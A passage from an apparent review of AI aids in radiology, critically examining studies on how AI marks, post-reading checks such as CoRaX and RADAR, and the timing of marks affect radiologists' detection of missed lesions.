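A stricter threshold could explain much of the lower sensitivity without AI. When radiologists had to report everything, they had to list doubtful lesions, and a score of 3 out of 5 ("indeterminate") was enough to count a lesion as a metastasis. When they reported only suspected metastases, they could leave the same lesion out. As expected with a stricter threshold, they identified fewer metastases and misjudged fewer benign lesions. They also spent less than half as long on each scan, so a shorter search may also have lowered sensitivity.

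The benefit of AI in the narrower task is better supported than the explanation for it. Sensitivity rose by 4.3 percentage points, and the share of benign lesions judged to be metastases almost didn't change. But the probability that readers rated a lesion above a non-lesion, a broader measure, hardly changed (0.65 to 0.66, p = 0.099).

The average also does not show what happened to unmarked metastases. The software missed 94 of the 324, which account for 564 readings across the six radiologists. In the narrower task, the radiologists identified metastases in 84 more readings with AI than without it. That net gain could combine 110 more readings on marked metastases, a rise of eight percentage points, with 26 fewer on unmarked ones, a drop of nearly five points.

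One result may show such a loss. When reporting every lesion, the three less experienced radiologists found 65% of all liver lesions without AI but 62% with it (p = 0.029). Their median reading time fell from 50 seconds to 35. The software marked only 17% of lesions smaller than 5 millimetres, while the six radiologists found 40% of these without it. The less experienced radiologists may have relied on the software for lesions it was bad at finding. But the more experienced radiologists found slightly more lesions with AI, and metastasis detection hardly changed in either group.

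Yoon and colleagues infer that the radiologists used the AI appropriately without relying on it too much. To show that, they would need separate results for the lesions the software missed.

### Checking the report after the reading

Another approach is to look for omissions after the radiologist has finished. In *Enhancing Radiological Diagnosis*, Awasthi, Le and colleagues (2024) describe CoRaX (Collaborative Radiology Expert), a system that does this using the X-ray, the finished report and a recording of the radiologist's gaze.

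One part of CoRaX looks for abnormalities in the X-ray that the report does not mention. Another predicts when, during the reading, the radiologist was looking at each unreported abnormality. CoRaX highlights the places where the radiologist's gaze rested in that interval. The radiologist then receives a "referral" that names the suspected abnormality and shows the highlighted region.

CoRaX can therefore highlight only places where the radiologist looked, so it cannot highlight a lesion the radiologist's eyes never reached. It is suited to correcting recognition and decision errors, which are the errors Awasthi and colleagues targeted and the ones a scanning routine is least likely to prevent.

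All the test results come from simulated errors. For the first test set, the researchers took 271 X-rays with 332 reported abnormalities and altered the reports to remove or deny 93 of the abnormalities, chosen at random. CoRaX identified 71 of the 93 (76%) and made nine false referrals. The 21% success rate in the abstract is 71 divided by all 332 abnormalities, including those still in the reports.

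For the correct referrals, the region CoRaX highlighted overlapped the true one by an average of 0.63, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). This average does not measure how often CoRaX found the correct region, although RSNA's *Collaborative AI Targets Perceptual Misses in Chest Radiography*, which covers the version published in 2025, describes it as success in 63% of cases.

The published version added a second test set, in which the researchers removed harder-to-see abnormalities. RSNA reports that they removed nearly 44% and that CoRaX corrected nearly 35%, with 31 misses and ten false referrals. If both percentages are shares of all abnormalities in the set, CoRaX found about four fifths of those removed.

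The simulation probably makes the task too easy, even in the harder set. Radiologists had reported every abnormality that the researchers removed, so the gaze recordings show them looking at lesions they recognised and, in these datasets, describing them aloud. In a real miss, a radiologist may give the lesion only a few brief glances, which would make the right moment harder to predict.

The first set also does not imitate satisfaction of search, because the researchers removed abnormalities from the reports at random, regardless of what else the X-ray showed. Some of these abnormalities were unlike a faint second lesion. CoRaX identified all ten enlarged hearts that were missing from the reports, but only 14 of 23 cases of atelectasis, in which part of a lung has collapsed.

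RSNA writes that radiologists accepted almost 86% of the referrals in the first set, but Awasthi and colleagues define an accepted referral as a correct one. RSNA also notes that CoRaX still needs validation with radiologists in clinical practice. It is therefore unknown how often radiologists would change their minds about a shadow they had looked at and dismissed if CoRaX pointed to it.

*Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) describes RADAR, a simpler system that doesn't use gaze data. RADAR compares boxes drawn by software with boxes drawn by the radiologist, and refers any software box that touches none of the radiologist's. The researchers tested it by deleting one of the radiologists' boxes in about 30% of the abnormal X-rays. RADAR found 78% of the deleted abnormalities, but only 44% of its referrals were correct. For every 100 deleted abnormalities, it would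 make 78 correct referrals and about 99 false ones.

Vutukuri and colleagues argue that this modest precision discourages over-reliance. It could also lead radiologists to dismiss referrals without much thought. RADAR ignores any software box that touches one of the radiologist's, so it can't refer a second lesion whose box overlaps the one drawn around the first.

Software can also learn from gaze in advance, so it doesn't need a recording of the current reader. *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) describes GazeX, a model trained on radiologists' gaze. In one example, GazeX pointed to a shadow behind the heart that only one of the radiologists had reported, but a single example can't show how often the model would help.

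### When to show the marks, and when to hide them

Marks shown from the start can save readers some searching, so they might help if readers miss second lesions because they run short of time or attention. In the CT experiment by Schartz and colleagues, readers with nodule marks found other abnormalities sooner. But readers who see the marks early also learn, before looking for themselves, where the software has found nothing.

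Some tests of this display on unmarked lesions have had worrying results. Among the few women with unmarked cancers in Gommers's study, radiologists recalled fewer when the software's output appeared immediately, though the low-risk label may have been part of the reason.

If the marks appear only after an unaided search, they can't draw the reader's eyes away during that search or end it early. Readers also judge a doubtful shadow before they learn that the software hasn't marked it. They might still withdraw a correct finding afterwards, but a rule allowing them only to add findings would prevent this. Delaying the marks doesn't prevent satisfaction of search when readers find the first lesion themselves, though a later mark may lead them to the second if the software detects it.

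In the MASAI screening trial, radiologists in the AI group read each mammogram first without marks and then with any marks the software had placed, according to Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Screening with AI found 244 cancers, compared with 203 for standard reading by two radiologists. But the trial also used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and it tested both uses of AI together. The result therefore can't show whether delaying the marks helps radiologists find cancers the software didn't mark.

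Delayed marks could reduce detection of unmarked lesions if readers shorten their first search because they expect help, the safety-net effect that Du-Crow and colleagues describe. Suppose a reader finds 80% of lesions when no marks will follow, but only 70% in a hastier first search when they will. If the software then marks 75% of the lesions and the reader finds 95% of those, overall detection rises from 80% to about 89%, while detection of unmarked lesions falls from 80% to 70%.

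An experimenter who records the reader's opinion only just before and just after the marks appear would miss this harm. Detection of unmarked lesions would be 70% both times, and the marks would seem to have raised overall detection by 19 percentage points instead of nine. To detect the loss, the experimenter needs a separate session in which readers know that no marks will follow. CoRaX and RADAR need the same test, since a radiologist who expects software to check the report may read less carefully.

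A third option is to let readers hide each mark once they have judged it. The letter searches suggest that this might help if a found target causes further misses by staying in view. In 2021, Adamo and colleagues listed blocking out marked abnormalities among the remedies that still needed research.

Hiding the AI's box leaves the lesion in view, and covering the lesion too might hide another abnormality beside it. Neither step would stop readers from relying on the software, because a reader who saw that it had marked nothing behind the heart would still remember that after the boxes were hidden.
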